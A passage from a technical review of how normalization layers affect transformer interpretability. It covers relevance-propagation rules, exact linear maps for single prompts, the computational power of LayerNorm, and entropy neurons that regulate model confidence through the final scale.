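Nanda also suggests an easier remedy, leaving the model unchanged and treating the scale as a constant when computing the gradient. He considers this principled if the model doesn't use normalization for meaningful computation, and "pretty broken" if it does.

Researchers who explain individual predictions use the same remedy for a different reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with a model's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs. Ideally it is conservative, meaning that the shares at each layer add up to the same total. A simple version multiplies each input coordinate by its gradient. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that LayerNorm breaks conservation almost completely in this version. If $R$ is the total relevance arriving at the layer's output,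 the total at its input is

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\text{Var}(x)+\epsilon}\Big)R$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance remains. This is because summing gradient times input over all coordinates gives the slope along the input vector itself, which is nearly zero under normalization. In the example above, the gradient gives $c$ a score of 0.18 and the rest of the stream −0.18, so the scores cancel even though the logit is 2.68.

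The proposed fix, the LN-rule, replaces the true Jacobian with $P/\sigma$. In code, one call detaches the denominator so that the gradient doesn't flow through it. The model's output stays the same. At the final normalization, gradient times input then becomes direct logit attribution, whose scores add up to the logit but can differ from the effect of removing a component.

Ali and colleagues tested the LN-rule by starting from a blank input and restoring its parts in order of estimated relevance. A good ordering should quickly restore the model's confidence in the correct class. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, plain gradient times input scored 0.847. Holding the normalization scale fixed, as the LN-rule does, raised the score to 0.907. Holding the attention weights fixed instead raised it to 0.855, and doing both gave 0.908. Across nine datasets of text, molecules and digit images,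 the LN-rule alone did better than the plain gradient every time, both on this test and on a second one that deleted the least relevant parts first. This is fairly good evidence that the rule helps rank inputs, though the models were all classifiers and the tests did not patch internal activations.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) derives the rule by linearizing the division around the zero vector instead of the actual input. At zero the scale has zero gradient, so each output coordinate depends only on its own input coordinate and passes all its relevance back to it. But real residual vectors are far from zero, so the derivation supports the rule more as a way to assign credit than as a way to predict the effects of interventions.

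Their faithfulness score compares how fast a prediction degrades when the most relevant tokens are removed first with how fast it degrades when the least relevant are removed first. For Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, gradient times input scored 0.18, the method of Ali and colleagues 7.85, and AttnLRP 10.93. The two higher-scoring methods both hold the normalization scale fixed, so the gap between them comes from AttnLRP's new rules for other operations. According to *Revisiting LRP*, relevance still isn't fully conserved because the existing rules ignore positional encoding.

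Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, applied these rules to attribution patching, keeping its formula but replacing the gradient with the coefficient from relevance propagation. On 100 indirect-object-identification prompt pairs, they measured how well each method's estimates correlated with real activation patching. Each cell of the table gives the correlation for ordinary attribution patching, then for RelP.

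| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP improved the residual-stream and MLP estimates in all eight models tested. This may not contradict the null result of Baroni and colleagues, because RelP changes more than normalization. It also rewrites the MLP activation function as the input times a gate, and holds the gate fixed. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues always applied both rules together, so the gate may account for much of the gain. The two studies also used different measures. An error that shrinks every estimate by the same factor does not affect a correlation, but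 it does count toward a sum of absolute errors. Running RelP on GPT-2 Small with only the LN-rule would show how much the normalization rule contributes.

### Exact linear maps for a single prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, detaches every nonlinear factor at once: the normalization scales, the MLP gates and the attention patterns. If the model's layers have no biases, its final output vector $y$ for a given prompt is then a linear function of the token embeddings $x_i$:

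$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}\,x_i$$

Golden calls the matrices $J_i^{+}$ the detached Jacobian. These matrices reproduced the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, but the ordinary Jacobian did not. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below $10^{-13}$ in double precision, so the remaining error comes from rounding.

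The matrices have very low effective rank, so a few directions account for most of their effect. For a prompt about the bridge out of Marin, a county north of San Francisco, many of the leading directions correspond to tokens such as "bridge" and "Golden". In three pilot examples, Golden also used a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" to steer models' responses to unrelated prompts towards the bridge. One model continued a sentence about the Grand Canyon with a hiking trail named after the bridge.

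Exact reconstruction is a weak test on its own because, for any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ to $y$, however the model computed $y$. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it combines the model's own weights with the recorded scales, gates and attention weights. But it holds those recorded values fixed, so it can't explain why a head attended to a particular token or why a gate opened.

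The map also holds at only one input. For a single RMSNorm, the map is division by the recorded scale, so doubling the input doubles the map's output while the real layer's output stays the same. Golden acknowledges that the matrices change drastically a short distance away, but considers this less important for language models because their inputs are always discrete tokens. That is reasonable for describing one finished prediction, but circuit analysts remove and swap activations inside the model, and the map's scales stay fixed when they do. Like an attribution graph, the map also misses components that act only through the scale.

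## What functions normalization can compute

An analysis that misses the scale loses little if the network doesn't use the scale to compute anything useful. But with suitable weights around the division, a network can use the scale for computations normally expected from an MLP.

### Reading out the scale

As explained earlier, the stream can contain a reference component, a fixed amount $k$ of a direction that nothing else uses. Normalization turns this component into $k/\sigma$, from which a later layer can recover the scale. This also gives the model a nonlinear function of everything else in the stream.

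In the smallest case, the stream has two coordinates, a signal $a$ and the constant $k$. Apart from a factor of $\sqrt 2$, RMSNorm turns them into

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+k^2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k}{\sqrt{a^2+k^2}}$$

The first is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The second peaks at $a = 0$ and falls equally on both sides. With $k = 1$, signals of −3, 0 and 3 give −0.95, 0 and 0.95 on the first curve, and 0.32, 1 and 0.32 on the second. If $a$ measured how favourable a review is, the first output would distinguish praise from criticism, and the second, strong opinions from neutral ones.

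LayerNorm needs a third coordinate to do this because subtracting the mean removes one degree of freedom. With two coordinates, its output depends only on the sign of their difference, so $(4, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ both become $(1, -1)$.

### Separating points that no line can separate

The standard test of whether a network is more than linear is exclusive or (XOR), which puts the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in one class and $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ in the other. A linear score can't separate the classes because the two scores in one class always add up to the same total as the two scores in the other, so it can't put both points of one class above a threshold and both points of the other below it.

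In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) solve the problem with linear maps and one normalization. They rotate the points by 45 degrees, so that the horizontal coordinate becomes $(x-y)/\sqrt 2$, and replace the vertical coordinate with the constant 0.5. They then scale each vector to length 1 and read off its vertical coordinate.

| Input | Horizontal coordinate | Length before division | Height after division |
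|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $(1,1)$ | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| $(0,1)$ | −0.71 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Any threshold between 0.58 and 1 now separates the classes. The constant 0.5 is the reference component, and the height indicates the scale.

Attribution with a cached scale would assign this network's whole output to the constant and none to $x$ or $y$, even though $x$ and $y$ alone determine the answer. This is because the height is 0.5 divided by the length, and the numerator is the same for all four inputs. The true gradient does a little better, since it is nonzero in the horizontal coordinate at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but it is zero at the other two points, where the curve peaks.

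### How far linear maps and LayerNorm can go

To study what this nonlinearity can do in general, Ni and colleagues measure the separation between two classes as the ratio of the scatter within the classes to the total scatter. A stack of linear layers can't lower this ratio below the best value a single linear map achieves, but they prove that adding one LayerNorm can, under a condition on the data. In the XOR example, the ratio is 1 after any linear map that doesn't send all the points to the same place, and the normalization lowers it to 0.

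Their main theorem states that a network alternating linear maps with LayerNorm, with only three neurons per layer, can correctly classify any $m$ samples with any labels. The number of normalization layers it uses is proportional to $m$. The proof builds the network by merging samples of the same class, one normalization at a time.

Suppose a linear map has placed four samples on a line, with class A at 0 and 4 and class B at 1 and 5. The construction takes the leftmost point and the next point of the same class, here 0 and 4. It shifts the line so that they sit at −2 and 2, raises every point to height 2, and scales each vector to length 1. Points at equal distances from the centre end up at equal heights, so both A samples move to 0.71, while the B samples move to 0.89 and 0.55. These heights become the new positions on the line. A second round centres the two B samples and merges them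 at 0.71, with class A at 0.99. A single threshold then separates the classes.

Another pair of points can happen to be symmetric about the same centre and would then merge too. With more than two classes this could mix up labels, so Ni and colleagues insert an extra normalization that breaks any such accidental symmetry, bringing the total to at most $2m$ layers.

With two classes, $m$ samples need at most $m-2$ merges. This gives a lower bound on the network's VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, given the right weights. A network of width 3 with $L$ normalization layers has a VC dimension of at least $L+2$. With 25 normalization layers, as many as in GPT-2 Small, the bound is only 27 points. The proof gives a method for memorizing samples one by one, and Ni and colleagues call their capacity results very loose.

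Their experiments show that trained networks can use some of this capacity. They assigned random labels to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, so that a network could only succeed by memorizing. A linear classifier reached 18.5 percent accuracy on the training images, and deeper linear networks did no better. Networks with LayerNorm and 256 neurons per layer reached 55.9 percent. On randomly labelled handwritten digits, the gain was much smaller, from 15.4 to 19.4 percent. Networks with batch normalization never beat the linear classifier, as expected, because batch normalization becomes linear after training.

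### Normalizing in groups

A single LayerNorm divides the whole vector by one scale, however wide the vector is. Ni and colleagues therefore split the vector into groups and normalized each group separately, which gives every group its own divisor. With 256 neurons in 32 groups and a depth of 8, the network memorized all the random labels on both datasets. It did much worse with 128 groups. Each group then has only two coordinates, which LayerNorm reduces to a sign, leaving almost no gradient for training.

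They also removed every activation function from a ResNet, a common image-recognition network, and trained it on the correctly labelled photographs. Test accuracy was 39.3 percent with batch normalization, 62.9 percent with LayerNorm and 86.7 percent with grouped normalization computed separately at each image position.

Grouping made little difference in ordinary transformers, which also have MLPs and softmaxes. The score on a German-to-English translation task rose from 35.0 to 35.2 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations), and the accuracy of a small image transformer rose from 88.8 to 89.3 percent. Extra nonlinearity from normalization seems to help much less when a network already has other sources of nonlinearity. Models that normalize queries and keys within each attention head already have a form of grouping, though researchers add this normalization for other reasons.

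### Amplifying a tiny signal

Theorists often study what transformers can compute in principle by choosing every weight of one by hand, and some of these constructions use normalization as part of the computation. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer for PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. PARITY is difficult for attention because attention averages over positions. Flipping one bit in a string of $n$ bits changes an average by only about $1/n$, but it always changes the correct answer.

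Their transformer gets every string right, but with less and less confidence. For even $n$, its output logit is

$$s = \pm\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ is a constant and the sign gives the answer. With $n = 1000$ and $c = 1$, the logit is about 0.0000015 in size, so the model assigns the correct answer a probability barely above one half.

To repair this, Chiang and Cholak add a layer that clears the stream and leaves only $(s, -s, 0, \dots, 0)$. The mean is zero, so LayerNorm only divides. If $\epsilon = 0$, the result is

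$$\Big(\pm\sqrt{d/2},\; \mp\sqrt{d/2},\; 0, \dots, 0\Big)$$

however small $s$ was. Another weight can then make the logit as large as one likes. In a stream of 18 dimensions, the first coordinate goes from 0.0000015 to 3.

With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, the same coordinate only reaches about 0.0005. $\epsilon$ hardly affects ordinary residual vectors, but it dominates when the whole vector is close to zero. Chiang and Cholak confirmed this by running their transformer. Its loss didn't depend on string length with $\epsilon = 0$, but with a positive $\epsilon$ it still grew towards that of random guessing as strings got longer.

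Computing PARITY doesn't require normalization. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, construct a four-layer transformer that computes it with ordinary softmax attention and no LayerNorm. They list setting $\epsilon$ to zero as one of the impractical assumptions they wanted to remove.

### The layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use normalization to build something like addressable memory. A transformer can count by attending equally to all earlier tokens, but this gives an average instead of a total. A count of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and 3/7 at position 7, so the values don't match when the model has to find an earlier position with the same count.

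The layer-norm hash removes the denominators. Position $i$ can also compute $1/i$, by averaging a value that is 1 at the first token and 0 elsewhere. It writes the count $x$ as the vector $(x/i,\, 1/i,\, -x/i,\, -1/i)$. The negative copies keep the mean at zero, a trick that Chiang and Cholak also use. Normalizing to length 1 cancels the common factor $1/i$ and gives

$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\, 1,\, -x,\, -1)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2}}$$

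which is the same at every position. One position uses $\phi(q)$ as its query, and earlier positions offer $\phi(k)$ as their keys. The attention score is

$$\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k) = \frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

This score equals 1 when $q = k$ and is smaller otherwise. The hash stores each number as an angle whose tangent is that number, and the score is the cosine of the difference between the angles for $q$ and $k$.

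Merrill and Sabharwal use this lookup to show that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer generates records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved in one step. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer averages the past moves to get that position, hashes it, and attends to the most recent step when the machine was there. If the number of generated tokens may grow as any polynomial in the input length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

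The construction assumes exact arithmetic and attention that puts all its weight on the highest score, however narrow the lead. For a query of 3, the keys 2, 3 and 4 score 0.990, 1 and 0.997. For numbers around 100, the gap between neighbours' scores is about five billionths, which 32-bit arithmetic would round away. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such constructions, notes that the errors become considerable when softmax attention replaces this idealized attention.

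The other idealization is a linear map before each normalization that selects the four relevant coordinates. Standard transformers normalize the whole stream at once, so the other content at a position changes the length of its key. Menary and colleagues describe this as interference between subspaces. If that content made the matching key 1 percent shorter, its score in the example would fall to 0.990, and the lookup would fail because the key for 4 would score highest.

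Yang and colleagues also give a lookup method that doesn't use normalization. If each position $j$ stores $j$ and $j^2$, a query for position $q$ can give each position the score $2qj - j^2$. The score is highest at $j = q$, where it exceeds every other position's score by at least 1. Its drawback is that the stored numbers grow without limit.

At fixed numerical precision, normalization doesn't change what transformers can compute in principle. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that layers without LayerNorm can simulate layers with it, and vice versa. It points out that a vector of fixed width has only finitely many possible values at this precision, so a sufficiently wide MLP can store LayerNorm's output for each one. That MLP would be impractically large, because a vector of 768 coordinates with 16 bits each has $2^{12288}$ possible values.

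### What normalization makes easier for attention

Normalization can also help the attention layer that reads its output. An attention score is a dot product between a key and a vector that depends on the query. Brody and colleagues apply the known result that a key inside the convex hull of the other keys (the region they enclose) can never score higher than all of them. Such a key is a weighted average of the others, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the largest.

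The key $(0.5, 0.5)$ lies inside the triangle formed by the keys $(4,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(-3,-3)$, so no query can give it the highest score. Even the query $(1,1)$, which points in the same direction, gives it a score of 1 and gives $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ scores of 4. After RMSNorm, all four keys have length $\sqrt 2$, and the same query gives the inner key a score of 2 and those two keys scores of 1.41. No point on a sphere lies inside the region enclosed by other points on the sphere, so every key whose direction differs from the others' can have the highest score for some query. However, keys that differ only in length become identical.

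Brody and colleagues tested this in a four-layer language model with a stream of only eight dimensions, trained on Wikipedia. Without the division, 51 percent of the keys entering the first layer and 32 to 37 percent of those entering the other three were unselectable, compared with none when the division was included. The model without the division also had a higher loss, although removing it may have slowed training for other reasons too.

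The guarantee applies to a head that can use the full stream. A head in GPT-2 Small reads only 64 of 768 dimensions, and discarding dimensions can move a key from the sphere into the convex hull of the other keys. For example, the key $(0,0,1)$ becomes $(0,0)$ for a head that reads only the first two coordinates, and other keys can easily surround it. But enclosing a typical point in 64 dimensions takes a very large number of keys, so unselectable keys are probably rare in a 64-dimensional head with or without normalization.

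Mean subtraction helps with a different task, finding the most frequent token in a sequence. A simple solution gives all tokens equal attention and averages them. After mean subtraction, every key is perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so a query parallel to that vector gives them all a score of zero. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer, eight-dimensional transformer on this task ten times with mean subtraction and ten times without. The models with mean subtraction learned to point their queries along the all-ones vector. The models without it also reached the solution but took three times as many steps.

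This is an effect on learning, because either model can represent the solution. As Brody and colleagues acknowledge, mean subtraction is linear. A head can also always attend equally to everything by setting its query weights to zero. Brody and colleagues report that both effects appear mainly in small models. They suspect that larger models learn other ways to compute a majority and that, in high dimensions, a key seldom lies inside the convex hull of the others.

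### From possible functions to trained models

A network's ability to represent a function is a poor guide to whether training will find it. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with as many layers and heads as their hand-built PARITY solution, and none learned the task under any of the many settings they tried. When they varied a single weight in the exact solution, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would have little chance of finding the right value. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise caution that their constructions don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps effectively.

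Language models also have less need to compute with normalization than the toy networks do. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to its own learned direction. A normalization layer computes only one scale per token, and that scale depends on everything in the residual stream. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove the division from every GPT-2 model with only a small increase in loss.

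If the original weights use the normalization scale, it is best suited to changes that should affect every component of the vector equally, because it divides them all by the same number. For example, a neuron could lengthen the final vector in a direction the unembedding ignores. Normalization would then shrink every logit by the same factor, which would make the model less confident without changing which token it ranks first.

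## Neurons that regulate confidence through the final scale

Trained language models do contain neurons that work roughly this way. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they mainly change the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when every token is equally likely. Some papers call these neurons "confidence neurons" instead.

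### Large weights with almost no effect on the logits

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) built a tool that draws a forward pass of GPT-2 as a graph and labels each neuron with the words it promotes. While browsing the graphs, they noticed that some neurons were active on nearly every prompt. They then checked this on 100 factual prompts in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks with 4,096 MLP neurons each. In each of the last six blocks, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active more than 85 percent of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but projecting those weights onto the vocabulary gave an unusually even distribution over tokens. Katz and Belinkov suggested that the neurons add something like a constant bias to the residual stream, but they ran no interventions to test this.

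Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a similar neuron by looking for large weights. The models they studied had been trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so they expected a neuron with large weights to do something useful. Most of the neurons with the largest weights responded to the start of a text. But in one retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium, the neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights had an effect on the logits that varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's.

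This neuron was in the last block, followed only by the final normalization and the unembedding. If it hardly changes the logits directly, it can only matter through the scale. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing its activation at increasingly large values, and did the same to 20 ordinary neurons from the last two blocks. Raising the entropy neuron's activation greatly increased the final scale and made the prediction much less certain, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. The loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident.

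### From a longer vector to a less certain prediction

Suppose the final residual vector has length 3 and, after normalization, gives three tokens logits of (4, 2, 0). An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The total length grows to 5 and the scale grows in proportion, so normalization multiplies every logit by 3/5.

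| Final vector | Length | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable part only | 3 | (4, 2, 0) | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| With the neuron's output | 5 | (2.4, 1.2, 0) | 0.72, 0.22, 0.07 | 0.75 |

This is equivalent to raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.67. Temperature is a number that users can divide the logits by to get more varied text. The neuron's direct logit attribution would be zero for all three tokens, even though the neuron lowers the top logit by 1.6.

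A perpendicular write must be long to have much effect, which may be why these neurons keep large weights despite weight decay. A neuron has more effect if the stream already contains a component in the same direction. For example, if the readable part has length 3, adding a null component of length 1 shrinks the logits by 5 percent, while lengthening an existing null component from 4 to 5 shrinks them by 14 percent.

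A neuron can also make the model more confident by cancelling part of a null component already in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron one block earlier, with output weights that pointed in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886). Raising its activation lowered both the scale and the entropy. A retrained GPT-2 Small had a more extreme pair of opposing neurons.

They also found cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, which they took as a sign that the mechanism may be more complicated. Cancellation could explain some of these cases. If the vector's null component points opposite to the neuron's output on some token, that output first shortens the vector and lengthens it only after cancelling that component.

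The ranking of the tokens stays the same in the example, but in a model with LayerNorm, the learned bias can occasionally change it. The bias adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division, so when the other contributions shrink, it has a larger relative effect and can reorder tokens with similar logits. RMSNorm has no such bias, so a change in the final scale alone never changes which token has the highest logit.

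### The effective null space of the unembedding

The example assumes that the unembedding ignores some directions. This is surprising in a real model, since GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits and could easily give every direction some effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* with a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular input directions and measures how strongly the matrix stretches each one. The singular values dropped sharply to nearly zero around index 755 of 768, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call the space spanned by these directions the effective null space. The entropy neurons they selected in GPT-2 Small write almost exclusively into it.

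One of these directions, the all-ones vector, is there because Stolfo and colleagues used folded weights. Writing along it can't raise the scale either. The other directions result from training.

Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, may be part of the reason. It encourages a model to store information redundantly, which could leave some directions unused. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had smaller singular values overall, and the difference was larger for the ten or so smallest. This comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't show that models need dropout to develop entropy neurons.

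### Separating the scale from the direct route

To find entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues looked in the last MLP layer for large output weights combined with a low value of

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \operatorname{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t\cdot w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $w$ is the neuron's output vector, $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, and the variance is over the whole vocabulary. The measure is low if the neuron has almost no effect on the logits, and also if it raises all of them by about the same amount, which the softmax would ignore.

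The experiment compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. It replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the model's loss, first with the final scale recomputed (the total effect) and then with the scale held at its original value. The paper calls the second measurement the direct effect, but earlier sections of this report use that name for the effect with the scale recomputed. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the effect with a fixed scale, sometimes several times as large. For the random neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly.

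This is compatible with the 49 percent attribution error that Baroni and colleagues measured in the same model, because they removed an attention head's whole output and looked at a single logit.

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis in six other models: GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. All had some last-layer neurons that wrote mostly into the least-used directions of the unembedding and acted partly through the scale. They measured the scale's share of a neuron's effect as one minus the ratio of the effect with the scale fixed to the total effect. For the entropy neurons, this share was about 80 percent in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia models and Gemma. The share isn't an exact division, because the effect through the scale and the remaining effect can partly cancel. Still, it suggests that in some models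 most of these neurons' effect doesn't depend on normalization.

Models can also adjust confidence without using the scale. Stolfo and colleagues describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the token's log frequency. Because these neurons act directly on the logits, attribution can detect them.

### Hedging on repeated text

Gurnee and colleagues had forced their neuron to take unusual values, which left open whether models use such neurons on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues examined neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small. When they capped its activation at the average, the model did slightly better on tokens it already predicted correctly and worse on tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one web text, for example, the model wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activation rose and reduced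 the resulting spike in the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had the same pattern of gains and losses.

In the worked example, the neuron's output raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.33 if the top token is correct and lowers it from 4.14 to 2.73 if the third token is correct. If the original probabilities were accurate, this hedging would raise the average loss by about 0.07. An entropy-raising neuron therefore lowers the average loss only where the model would otherwise be overconfident.

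Repeated text can make a model overconfident, because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and predict that the same token will follow again. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from web text and placed each one twice in a row. During the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both fell sharply, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When they capped neuron 2378 at its average level from the first copy, the entropy fell by up to a further 70 percent.

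Verbatim repetition of 100 tokens is rare in ordinary writing, so the neuron usually matters less than that figure suggests. In 1,000 web texts that repeated a sequence of six tokens, capping the same neuron lowered entropy by up to 20 percent, which is still a large effect for one neuron out of 36,864. Another entropy neuron, number 2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition. Lower confidence makes sense there, because a second "Mr." in a text about Mr. Smith may introduce someone else.

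Stolfo and colleagues also traced what drives neuron 2378. They forced the strongest induction head, in layer 5, to attend only to the first token of the text, which effectively switches it off. The neuron's average activation during the second copy fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation fell only to about 8. So the neuron seems to respond to a general signal that the text is repeating, and much less to which tokens are being repeated. The head probably doesn't send this signal straight to the neuron, because its direct contribution to the neuron's input often had the wrong sign. An attention head in the last layer and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contributed more and may pass the signal on.

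An attribution graph treats the normalization scales as fixed, so pruning would probably remove this whole branch, even though capping the neuron's activation can change the model's entropy by a fifth or more.

### The same neurons in a norm-free model

If entropy neurons act through the final scale, they should stop working in a model whose final scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium. They ranked the neurons in the last MLP by the size of their output weights divided by their LogitVar. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 were the top three in the original model, the norm-free model and the control that had ordinary fine-tuning. (These numbers don't match those of Gurnee and colleagues, who studied separately trained copies.) The effective null space was also similar in all three models, and the neurons still wrote mainly into it.

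They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average on 1,000 text sequences. In the original model, replacing any one of the three neurons raised the loss, and replacing neuron 3144 raised it most. In the norm-free model, these replacements had no measurable effect. Replacing all three at once in the original model lowered the entropy by over 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent, while neither changed in the norm-free model.

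Part of this result follows from the design, because with a constant divisor, output that lies entirely in the null space can't reach the logits. More informatively, the neurons kept their distinctive weights but had no noticeable effect through any other path. This supports the claim that their effect in the original model depends on the scale.

The neurons also weakened in the control model, which was fine-tuned with normalization left in place. Its effective null space was slightly smaller than the original model's, and its top neuron overlapped somewhat with directions whose singular values were just above zero. Baroni and colleagues suspect their fine-tuning settings caused the weakening but haven't confirmed it. To judge the effect of removing normalization fairly, the norm-free model should therefore be compared with the control, where the neurons still had a reduced but clear effect.

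Baroni and colleagues write that ablating GPT-2 XL's top three neurons increased confidence "rather than" decreasing it, and present this as a difference from the smaller models. But the lower entropy they report for GPT-2 Medium also means higher confidence, so it is unclear in which direction GPT-2 XL differed.

### Copying from the context

The link to induction heads suggested that entropy neurons might suppress copying from the prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They classified the answer "Italy" as copying the context, "France" as using stored knowledge, and anything else as a third category.

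They studied five models and selected last-layer neurons with a low LogitVar and a large share of their output in the effective null space. They didn't require large weights, because in Llama-3-8B the neurons that met the other two criteria had smaller weights than average. The selected groups were tiny, such as 12 of 8,192 neurons in Phi-1.5. They replaced the activations of each group with their averages and compared the result with that of 100 random groups of the same size. The last two columns of the table show the averages for the random groups in brackets.

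| Model | Answers whose category changed | Percentile among random groups | Other answers that became copies | Stored-knowledge answers that became copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
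| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but only the Mistral-7B results clearly fit the idea that these neurons protect stored knowledge from the context. Ablating these neurons changed more answers than most random ablations did, although at least 99 percent of answers stayed in the same category. In four of the models, the shift towards copying came mainly from answers that had been neither copied from the context nor drawn from stored knowledge. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, the ablation turned fewer stored-knowledge answers into copies than random ablations did.

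The result also depends on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, setting the neurons to their median instead of their mean changed only 0.1 percent of answers, which put them at the 84th percentile of the random groups. Setting them three standard deviations above the mean changed 99.5 percent, but this seems to have broken the model rather than changed how it weighs its sources.

These changes also probably didn't come from the final scale. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top-ranked token as its answer. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, so a change in its final scale alone can't change the top token. The answers must have changed because the selected neurons also affect the logits directly. The experiment therefore measures the direct effects of neurons that write mostly, but not entirely, into the null space. Repeating the ablation in the other models with the scale held fixed would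 show whether the same answers still change.

### Confidence after post-training

After a language model's initial training, developers usually post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This also changes the model's confidence, often making it overconfident. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked whether entropy neurons could explain this change. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar.

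In each of the five comparisons, the base and post-trained versions shared at least eight of these ten neurons. The shared neurons also had nearly the same ratio of weight size to the logarithm of LogitVar. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't account for the change in confidence.

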